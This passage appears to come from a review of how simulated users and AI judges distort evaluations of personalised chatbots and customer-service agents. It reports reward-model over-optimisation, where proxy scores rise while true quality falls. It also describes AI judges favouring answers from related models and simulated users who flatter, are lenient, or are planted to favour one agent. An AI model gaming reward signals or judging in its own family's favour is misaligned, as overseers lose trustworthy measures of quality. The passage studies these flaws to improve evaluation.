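One cause is that each simulated user compared a best-scoring response with a worst-scoring one, while the people in PRISM and the Reddit annotators often chose between responses of similar quality.

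The simulated users also always choose the response they score higher. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, even a method that knew their scores exactly could predict only 95% of choices when one response scores three points higher, and 62% when it scores half a point higher. Easy pairs and perfect consistency alone could produce a gap as large as the one between PersonalLLM and PRISM.

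The amount of data also differed. LoRe learned from 45 choices for each simulated training user and 9 for each new one, but on PRISM it had fewer than four choices per person in both groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because on Reddit LoRe had 100 choices per training user and 50 per new user, and its accuracy there was even lower.

The simulation's "new" users also resemble its training users more closely than PRISM's new participants resemble theirs. With the smallest α, almost every simulated user is close to one of the ten reward models. A thousand training users supply about a hundred examples of each type, so a new user is nearly a copy of many users in LoRe's training data.

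A simulation could separate some of these causes. Researchers could keep the weighted sums but pair responses at random, add realistic mistakes and supply only four choices per user. If LoRe then scored close to 71%, PRISM would give little reason to think the weighted sum is wrong. A score of 85% would suggest that people's tastes probably have a different structure.

### How much the simulated users disagree

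A simulation can favour personalised methods without sharing their formula. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on two simulated populations and one human one. The first simulated population, the paper's version of PersonalLLM, has eight users, each of whom is a single reward model rather than a mixture of several. The second, P-SOUPS, has users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The human data come from the five most active Reddit annotators.

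The table shows how accurate three of the methods are with the largest amount of training data. The last, Personalized RM, learns from everyone's choices together but adds a learned code for each user.

| Method | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS | Reddit annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 74% | 49% | 64% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 86% | 68% |

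Personalized RM gained 14 and 37 points over the single model in the simulations, but only 4 points with people. A separate reward model for each user gained 12 and 31 points in the simulations and lost 2 with people. Neither method assumes that a user's preferences are a weighted sum of shared rewards, so a formula shared by the method and the simulated annotators can't explain why both methods did better in the simulations.

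Dong and colleagues attribute this to how much room each population leaves for personalisation. At least one user disagreed with the others on every comparison in P-SOUPS and on 87% of those in PersonalLLM, but the Reddit annotators were unanimous about half the time. A majority vote matched each Reddit annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so even a perfect personalised method could improve on it by only 13 to 19 percentage points. In P-SOUPS, the majority vote matched each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time.

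The simulated users were also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgments from which to measure the annotators' consistency, but they think it is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The simulations thus share with personalised methods the assumption that differences between people are large and stable. Every personalised method benefits from this assumption, so comparing two of them would not reveal the problem.

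Personalisation may gain more than four points in other settings, because five annotators judging summaries probably disagree less than a varied public judging a chatbot's advice. LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is consistent with this.

The simulations also made personalisation look more harmful. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that scored 92% on a safety test and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its safety score fell to 88% with PersonalLLM users and 82% with P-SOUPS users, but was 93% with the Reddit annotators. Exaggerating the differences between users can apparently make a method's harms look larger, as well as its benefits.

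### People as judges of personalised replies

Predicting recorded choices is easier than writing replies that people like. Two teams trained personalised systems on simulated users and then asked real people to judge the replies.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) presents PReF, which uses the same weighted sum as LoRe. Users' choices can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Reward factorisation approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. One contains each user's weights, and the other shows how much the two responses in each pair differ on each base reward. PReF then asks a new user the questions that will most quickly reduce uncertainty about their weights.

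This calculation needs several users to judge the same pair, but each PRISM participant had their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model play PRISM participants and produce 50 judgments per prompt. After ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF's replies won 80.2% of comparisons with non-personalised ones. A language model supplied the preferences and another judged the replies, though the paper presents this as a result on PRISM. LoRe's result on PRISM, by contrast, is based on the participants' own choices.

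For their human study, Shenfeld and colleagues learned the base rewards from 84 simulated users, each played by a language model with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. They then had 28 volunteers make 15 choices each, which PReF used to learn how much weight each person gave to the base rewards. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a personalised version. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). On simulated users of the same kind as those in training, PReF scored 83% after ten answers and 85% after twenty. The paper calls these two figures win rates in one place and prediction accuracy in another, so it is unclear how much worse PReF did with the volunteers.

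FSPO, the method of Singh and colleagues, makes no assumption about weighted sums. It puts a few of a user's choices into the language model's prompt and trains the model to work out from them what the user would prefer next. The circularity comes from the simulated users and the judge. Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and location. When a persona's description didn't settle which of two replies the persona would prefer, a model such as GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description that would justify the choice. This cut the uncertainty in the personas' choices from 0.64 to 0.13, where 0 is certainty and 0.69 is a coin toss. GPT-4o then read the finished description and judged which reply suited the persona.

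With these simulated users, FSPO's replies beat the original language model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when FSPO first wrote a description of the user and used it to answer. In the human study, 50 people each made nine choices and then judged replies to eleven questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model. The paper doesn't specify whether this version wrote descriptions, so the drop from the simulated result is either 14 or 22 points. Part of the drop may be due to a stricter test, because Singh and colleagues made the original model match FSPO's length, formatting and number of viewpoints in the human study so that FSPO couldn't win on those grounds.

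Both human results are well above 50%, so training on simulated users did produce replies that people liked. It is less clear that people liked them because they were personalised. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a model trained on the same preferences without personalisation beat the original model 72.4% of the time, so most of FSPO's advantage over the original model was available without knowing anything about the user. Their human study left out this non-personalised model. It did compare FSPO with a second model, trained to imitate varied replies, and FSPO won 72.3% of the time, but that model had not learned from preferences in the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues' human study also left out a non-personalised model trained on the same preferences, and compared PReF only with GPT-4o's ordinary replies.

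### Two formulas for how people choose

The tests so far vary what people want, but a simulation also has to assume how those wants lead to choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on this question, using agents that act over many steps, such as a delivery van moving around a grid. Annotators watch two short clips of the van and choose the better one, and a program infers from these choices how much reward each event deserves.

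The usual formula, called partial return, assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead consider regret, which is how far the van's actions fall short of the best possible ones. For a van whose moves have predictable results,

regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end)

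where the value of a position is the total reward that the van would collect from there if it acted perfectly.

Suppose every step costs 1 and the van starts five steps from its goal, so the starting value is −5. In one clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the other it moves two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so this formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a regret difference of 4, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

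Knox and colleagues first tested two learning programs, one that assumed people choose by partial return and one that assumed they choose by regret. They generated 100 random delivery grids with known rewards and simulated choices between clips, and each program learned from choices that followed its own assumption. They then measured how well a van would perform if it acted on the learned rewards. The regret program reached near-optimal performance more often, regardless of the number of choices or whether the simulated annotators made mistakes.

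Knox and colleagues also identify a weakness of partial return that real data would not fix. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it from -1 to 1. Both clips in the example now have a partial return of 2, so the formula still predicts that either is equally likely to be chosen. The choices are therefore compatible with rewards that would make the van drive around forever and avoid its goal. Regret changes when the best course of action changes, so a program that assumes regret can distinguish the two sets of rewards.

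To find out which formula people follow, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people on a single ten-by-ten grid. Both formulas predicted the choices better than chance, but neither was very accurate. On average, regret assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the choice a person actually made, and partial return assigned roughly 54%.

Both programs then learned from the same human choices. With small samples, the regret program more often produced a near-optimal van. With roughly 180 choices or more, both always produced one, and the regret program's van usually earned only slightly more. The ranking from the simulation thus held up with people. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial return program, which without them did worse than a van that moved at random.

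The human test was not fully independent either. The researchers taught participants the dollar value of each event and told them the aim was to maximise the van's earnings. They also discarded the answers of people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Participants chose in their own way, but the researchers supplied the goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people turn a known goal into choices, but offers little evidence of what people want when nobody has given them a goal.

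The result also applies less to chatbots than to robots. The two formulas agree when both clips start from the same position, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if no further conversation follows. The choice of formula could still matter when people compare parts of a longer conversation.

### Gold reward models

Studies of over-optimisation replace people with a single reward model. Over-optimisation happens when a language model is trained so far towards a high reward-model score that its replies get worse. Measuring this with people would require new ratings at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this by treating the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. The researchers used the gold model to label pairs of replies,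 trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. For the simplest kind of optimisation, in which the language model writes many replies and the proxy picks the best, the curve had the form

gold score = d × (a − b·d)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

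The simulation makes this curve easy to measure, but the gold model and the proxies are the same kind of system. If both overrate long replies, a language model that learns to ramble will raise both scores, and the test will record an improvement where people would see none. Imitating another reward model may also be easier for a proxy than imitating people. Both effects would make over-optimisation look milder than it is.

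*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated and human feedback directly. When the researchers trained on human preferences and had people judge the results, quality rose and then fell, as it had with the gold model. The same decline appeared with simulated annotators when the researchers made them differ from one another and flipped a quarter of their choices at random. It disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences with little variation. In this case, the consistency that raises scores on simulated users hid a failure that occurs with real ones.

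## Experiments that give people and simulated users the same task

The gap between LoRe's results on simulated users and on PRISM could have several causes. Researchers can remove most of them by giving people and simulated users the same task and the same systems to judge. Any large difference that remains probably comes from how simulated users differ from people.

Such a difference could have two explanations. The simulator may be unlike people. For example, if simulated customers state their requests unusually clearly, every customer-service agent (a language model that can look up and change orders) will succeed more often than it would with real customers. Or the evaluation may be circular, meaning that the simulator shares something with one of the systems and this raises that system's score more than the others'.

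Suppose agent A solves 60% of its tasks with human users and agent B solves 58%. With a simulator unrelated to either agent, they solve 72% and 70%. With a simulator built on the same language model as A, they solve 75% and 69%. Both simulators overstate the agents' success rates, but only the related one changes A's lead, from 2 points to 6. To detect this effect, an experiment needs at least two agents, a related and an unrelated simulator, and human users for comparison.

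### PRISM-X

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people picked each model's reply to their opening message, and how they rated the model from 0 to 100 after a longer conversation.

| Model | How it was made | Picked first | Rating relative to the base model |
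|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Trained further on PRISM choices, with a learned code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | Trained further on everybody's PRISM choices together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | Unchanged Llama, with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Each participant's code in the personalised model is a weighted sum of shared components, an assumption much like LoRe's. The assumption could not inflate the score here, because real people judged the model.

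Participants had four sets of conversations: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. For each set, they chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes and then ranked them.

Kirk and colleagues then ran the experiment again with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, their own description of how an AI should behave, and a statement of their values. In one condition, it ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it held four conversations of its own before ranking them.

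The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants. It uses Kendall's τ to measure individual agreement. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| | GPT-4o reads the person's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own | The person's own consistency |
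|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the models' overall strengths with those from human rankings | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Average τ with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Person's favourite model identified | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Four models make six pairs, so a τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 3.7 pairs in the person's order, and a τ of 0.11 means about 3.3. Random guessing would average 3. The benchmark of 0.57, or 4.7 pairs, comes from comparing each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same trial. It is probably high, since people's rankings and ratings might agree less if given a week apart.

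The overall correlations are almost perfect, but they are based on only four models. Swapping the top two scores in the human ratings above would still give a correlation of 0.96 with the original ratings. GPT-4o made a similar swap when it read the real conversations, rating the pooled model above the personalised one, whereas people had rated them the other way round. It ranked all four models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations.

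### Average quality and personal taste

GPT-4o could get the averages right from general information about what people like. Simulated and real users had about the same tendency to rank longer, more specific and more flattering conversations first.

Position bias distorted individual rankings much more than averages. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last in only 7.2%. People did so in 24.1% and 28.6% of trials. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every trial, so each model benefited about equally often and the bias largely cancelled out over 1,855 trials. In any single trial, though, the bias could easily hide what the person would have preferred.

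Whether these errors matter depends on the claim. Training on PRISM choices improved the model for the average participant, and researchers would have reached the same conclusion from the simulation. But the case for personalisation depends on the gap between the personalised and pooled models, which was only 1.5 points out of 100 in people's ratings. That gap was statistically significant, but the difference in the share of people who ranked each model first was not. The two simulated conditions gave different results about which model was better.

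Errors in simulating individual users can also bias such a comparison. Suppose half of users like short answers and half like long ones. The personalised model gives each user the length they like, while the pooled model always gives long answers. Real users who like short answers prefer the personalised model, and the rest have no preference. If GPT-4o ignores the profiles and always prefers long answers, the pooled model wins with the simulated users who should like short answers and ties with the rest.

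Language models predict a person's judgments slightly better when they have better information about that person. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies, with "neutral" as a third option, and then explained their decisions while watching a replay. The researchers gave language models up to eight of an annotator's past judgments, with or without the explanations, and asked the models to predict new ones. In the best configuration, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 48.2% to 58.1%. Averaged over all configurations, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

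He and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned anything about the particular annotator, by giving them another annotator's judgments instead. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so some of the information was specific to the annotator. But the models did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's most common answer.

### How the conversations differed

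In PRISM-X, GPT-4o's conversations also covered a narrower range of topics than the participants' did. It favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or UK immigration. The range narrowed most in the conversations about emotional wellbeing, where the participants varied most.

The simulated users were also far more flattering. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored users' messages from 1 to 10 for excessive praise and agreement. The simulated users averaged 3.41 and the people 1.18. On naturalness, which covers features such as informal wording and grammatical slips, the simulated users averaged 2.27 and the people 7.28.

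The models behaved differently with simulated users than with people. In conversations with people, more flattery from either side tended to bring more from the other in the next turn, but a more flattering message from a simulated user tended to bring a less flattering reply from the model. Researchers who test chatbots with these simulated users could therefore miss a tendency to become more flattering over a long conversation.

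Most of these differences show that the simulator is unlike people. PRISM-X also has a possible source of circularity. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the participant for about half of the prompted models, and the simulated users drew on much of the same personal information as those summaries. If this overlap had helped, the prompted model should have done better with simulated users than with people, but it came last with both. This is only modest evidence against inflation, because the result also includes prompted models without a GPT-4o summary. A clearer test would repeat the experiment with an unrelated model simulating the participants.

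Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as common but relatively naive, and do not treat its accuracy as the best that simulation can achieve.

### Personalisation in three stages

A personalised chatbot has to learn facts about its user, decide which matter for a new request, and use them in its answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared people with language models at each stage.

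In the first stage, Llama 3.3 extracted lasting facts about users from real conversations and from three synthetic datasets. Human annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that somebody was learning French. Real users also ask for fiction, and after one request for an invented cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. Synthetic conversations contain fewer requests that lead to such errors, so they make the task look easier than it is.

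In the second stage, three people and five language models judged whether each of 3,969 facts should affect the answer to a particular request. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.426 between people and 0.597 between models, but 0.300 between a person and a model. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The five models came from five companies, so a researcher who used one to check another could have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

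In the third stage, the language models answered each request with and without the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. The annotators then compared the two answers on a five-point scale. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one. On average, the answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly with personalisation, while those from Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 got worse. All five AI judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did.

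The AI judges' ratings also correlated weakly with people's, at about 0.37 for the best judge. The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other, which limits how well any judge can predict them. But this disagreement doesn't explain why all five AI judges erred in the same direction.

The annotators were also judging replies based on facts about other people. A person might welcome a reference to their own job that a stranger finds pointless. In the PReF and FSPO studies, people usually preferred the replies written for them, though not necessarily because of the personalisation.

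This experiment comes closer than PRISM-X to detecting circularity, because the same five models wrote and judged the answers, and people judged them too. Some models often mention a fact about the user openly, with a phrase such as "given your interest in machine learning". Zhang and colleagues found that the models that did this more often when writing also tended to reward it more when judging. The rank correlation was 0.90, which for five models means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. People scored answers with an open mention only 0.03 points higher on average.

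A model's preferences as a writer thus seem to carry over to its judging, which is one way self-preference could arise. These preferences do not always lead to higher scores for personalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned facts openly in only 5% of its answers and, as a judge, marked such mentions down by 0.39 points. Five models are a small sample, and the correlation concerns one habit rather than the total advantage each judge gives its own answers.

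Training on human judgments helped at the second stage. Qwen3-4B, a small model, agreed with the majority of annotators on only 26.7% of the facts it marked as relevant before training, and on 61.1% after. At the third stage, reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3, no better than the stronger AI judges.

### Customers with a problem to solve

Taste matters less in customer service, where the agent's change is either right or wrong. The benchmark τ-bench (unrelated to Kendall's τ) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A simulated customer receives instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent must find the order, follow the company's rules and make the exchange. A program then checks the company's database and, where the task requires it, the information the agent gave.

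In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer model, which many benchmark reports treat as a detail, changed the score by almost 9 points.

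GPT-4o did not get an unusually high score when it played both roles, which is weak evidence that sharing a model does not always inflate results. But the experiment tested only one agent, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o customers would have given a rival agent an even lower score.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose them, they ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and took three tasks from each level of success, from no successful runs to five. The agent's average success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50% in those runs. With American participants it was 45.2%.

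This difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On the tasks where it succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans.

Some of this pattern is probably due to chance. An agent that can solve a task 30.8% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about 16% of cases. Choosing tasks that the agent failed every time therefore includes some that it failed by bad luck, and these will look easier when anyone tries them again. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with a prompt asking the simulated customers to be less polite, 11 moved to a different level, so the levels were not very stable. They could have removed this problem by rerunning the chosen tasks with the original prompt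 and comparing people with those new results.

The differences between groups are less likely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks, because the groups drew on the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, but testing with a single simulated customer did not reveal these differences.

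The causes of failure also differed between conversations with simulated customers and those with human customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer was more often at fault. A developer who relied on the simulation might work on the agent's own mistakes and neglect how it handles confused customers.

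### Thirty-one simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave all 165 τ-bench tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

The conversations suggest why. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave other details only when asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People also complained and repeated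 themselves when the agent made a mistake, while simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach.

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four smaller models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions. An unrealistic simulator can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better.

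A more detailed prompt did not fix the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave less information at the start. Both changes brought it closer to people, but it also expressed twice as much uncertainty as they did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study also compared the ratings that people and GPT-5.1 gave to the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were much higher than people's for how human-like the agent was, higher for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check was also an unreliable standard, since people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures.

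These results are strong evidence that simulated customers differ from real ones, but they do not show that any simulator favours a related agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same. But no people worked with the Gemini agent, so the study has no human result for checking the difference between the two agents.

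### Simulators that favour one agent

Developers could try to screen simulators with one of several existing test suites. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, examined whether such suites detect serious faults. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like apps and games, and had a simulated user replay each session with a new agent. They then planted ten faults in the simulated users, one at a time, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or accepting broken work.

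Of three existing suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. All three missed favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one chosen agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback. The suites measure things like whether a simulated user writes naturally, pursues the right goal and stays in character, and a biased one can still do all three. A simulated user's resemblance to people is therefore not enough to rule out circularity.

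The researchers' own suite detected the favouritism by comparing simulated users' rankings of the agents with real users' rankings. Kendall's τ between the two fell by 0.04 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08). SimulatorArena's nearest equivalent measure fell by a similar amount, 0.03, but this didn't count as a detection because the confidence interval included zero.

The new suite detected all ten faults. This result is somewhat circular, because the researchers designed the suite in response to gaps that the same faults had exposed. A fairer test would use faults that someone else chose.

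The favouritism was also artificial, because the researchers had told the simulated user which agent to prefer. The experiment shows that the three suites would probably miss such a bias, but it doesn't show how often simulators develop one by themselves. An ordinary simulated user in the same study was too lenient when it asked two agents for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent made the images and the other only supplied prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both packages "perfect". Such leniency hides differences between agents without favouring either.

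Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, with a τ of 0.67 and 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order. The simulator with the best overall score, built on Sonnet 5, ordered 26 pairs the same way as real users. Choosing a simulator by overall score would therefore have given a less accurate ranking of the agents.

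This study has nine agents, several simulators and a ranking from real users, which is most of what is needed to detect natural favouritism. But the published comparison gives each simulator's agreement over all the agents together, which doesn't show whether any simulator overrates agents from its own family. The ranking from real users is also not fully independent, because the same Claude model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users as positive or negative.

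### The case for simulators

Defenders of simulated users can accept most of these findings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. A developer can run the same 165 tasks after every change to an agent, whereas a person who has already solved a task can't come to it fresh. In PRISM-X, 530 people spent an average of 52 minutes each comparing four models. That is about 460 hours in total, or roughly £5,500 in pay at £12 an hour, and testing a fifth model would have meant inviting them back.

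The evidence also supports using simulators to find large differences. GPT-4o correctly separated the two models trained on PRISM choices from the two that were not, in both versions of the twin experiment. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked five of six pairs of agents correctly. This may be good enough for a developer who wants to discard the ten worst of twenty variants of an agent.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulators for a broad comparison and then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. Researchers would report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same. Seshadri and colleagues add that benchmarks should use several simulators, since one may give an unusual result. Detecting circularity would require people to test at least two agents, including one related to the simulator.

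A human check of this size can confirm large gains more easily than small ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected 495 conversations per agent. At a success rate near 64%, the standard error of the difference between two agents is about 3 percentage points if the conversations are independent. A lead of 10 points would be clear, but a lead of 2 points could easily be chance.

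## Training experiments with related and unrelated AI judges

Researchers can fairly easily test two systems with both a related and an unrelated AI judge, because they can train the systems themselves and then have several judges compare the same answers. The same test is hard to do with simulated users.

### The preference leakage experiment

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained two smaller "student" models on each set of answers, one starting from Mistral 7B and the other from Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that the students would not already have picked up another model's habits.

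Student models of the same kind but with different teachers then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). The judges, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA, compared their answers. These students were linked to a judge only through their training data, unlike some search systems, which contain their own judge as a component.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues compute a term for each student:

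term = (win rate under the related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The average is the student's mean win rate under two judges, its own teacher and its opponent's. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under its opponent's, a gap of 20 percentage points, the average is 50% and the term is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The leakage score for a pair of students is the mean of their two terms.

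One of the real comparisons was between the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers and the one trained on Gemini's. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the AlpacaEval questions when GPT-4o judged but only 36.8% when Gemini did, which gives a term of 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, for a term of 16.9%. The leakage score is the average of the two terms, 18.4%. Under each judge, the student trained on that judge's answers won overall.

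The table gives the scores averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a follow-up test.

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
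| LLaMA and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

### What the score leaves open

The main experiment has no human ratings for comparison, so it can't show which judge is wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini differed by 18.3 points on the win rate of GPT-4o's student. If people would have agreed with Gemini, only GPT-4o inflated its student's win rate, by the full 18.3 points. If people's ratings would have been halfway between the two, each judge inflated its own student's win rate by about 9 points.

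A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the score measures only disagreement between the two judges. If GPT-4o and LLaMA both overrate the sort of answer they both write, their ratings would agree and the score would be near zero, even if people liked both students less than the judges did. This is plausible because each had a high score when paired with Gemini, and models from different companies often make the same errors.

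In a small human check by Li and colleagues, three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the majority decided each comparison. Measured against these majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the Gemini pairs came from Gemini. But with 100 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the check can detect only large differences.

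The exact scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. When the researchers reworded the Arena-Hard prompt, the score rose from 28.7% to 38.7% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from −1.5% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini is well established, but a difference of a few points between two conditions may mean little.

### Close and distant relatives

For the remaining comparisons, Li and colleagues mostly used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with high leakage. The table shows the results for judges more distantly related to the generator.

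| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance conditions, the researchers trained a Mistral student on GPT-4o's answers, then trained a fresh Mistral model on that student's answers. The second student was not trained on GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o's judgments favoured it almost as much as the first. A developer could therefore use training data from a small open model and still have a circular evaluation, without knowing which larger model's answers the small one had been trained on.

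The same-series condition used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and the different-series condition used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop to 2.8% may overstate the benefit of using less closely related judges, because older judges are probably less consistent. A judge that often picks at random pulls both students' win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the score whatever the judge's preferences.

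The training method mattered at least as much as the relationship. The 23.6% leakage score comes from fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The DPO students first learned from human-written answers. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better answer in each pair, but other models had written both. When the researchers put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt without any training, the score was −2.7%.

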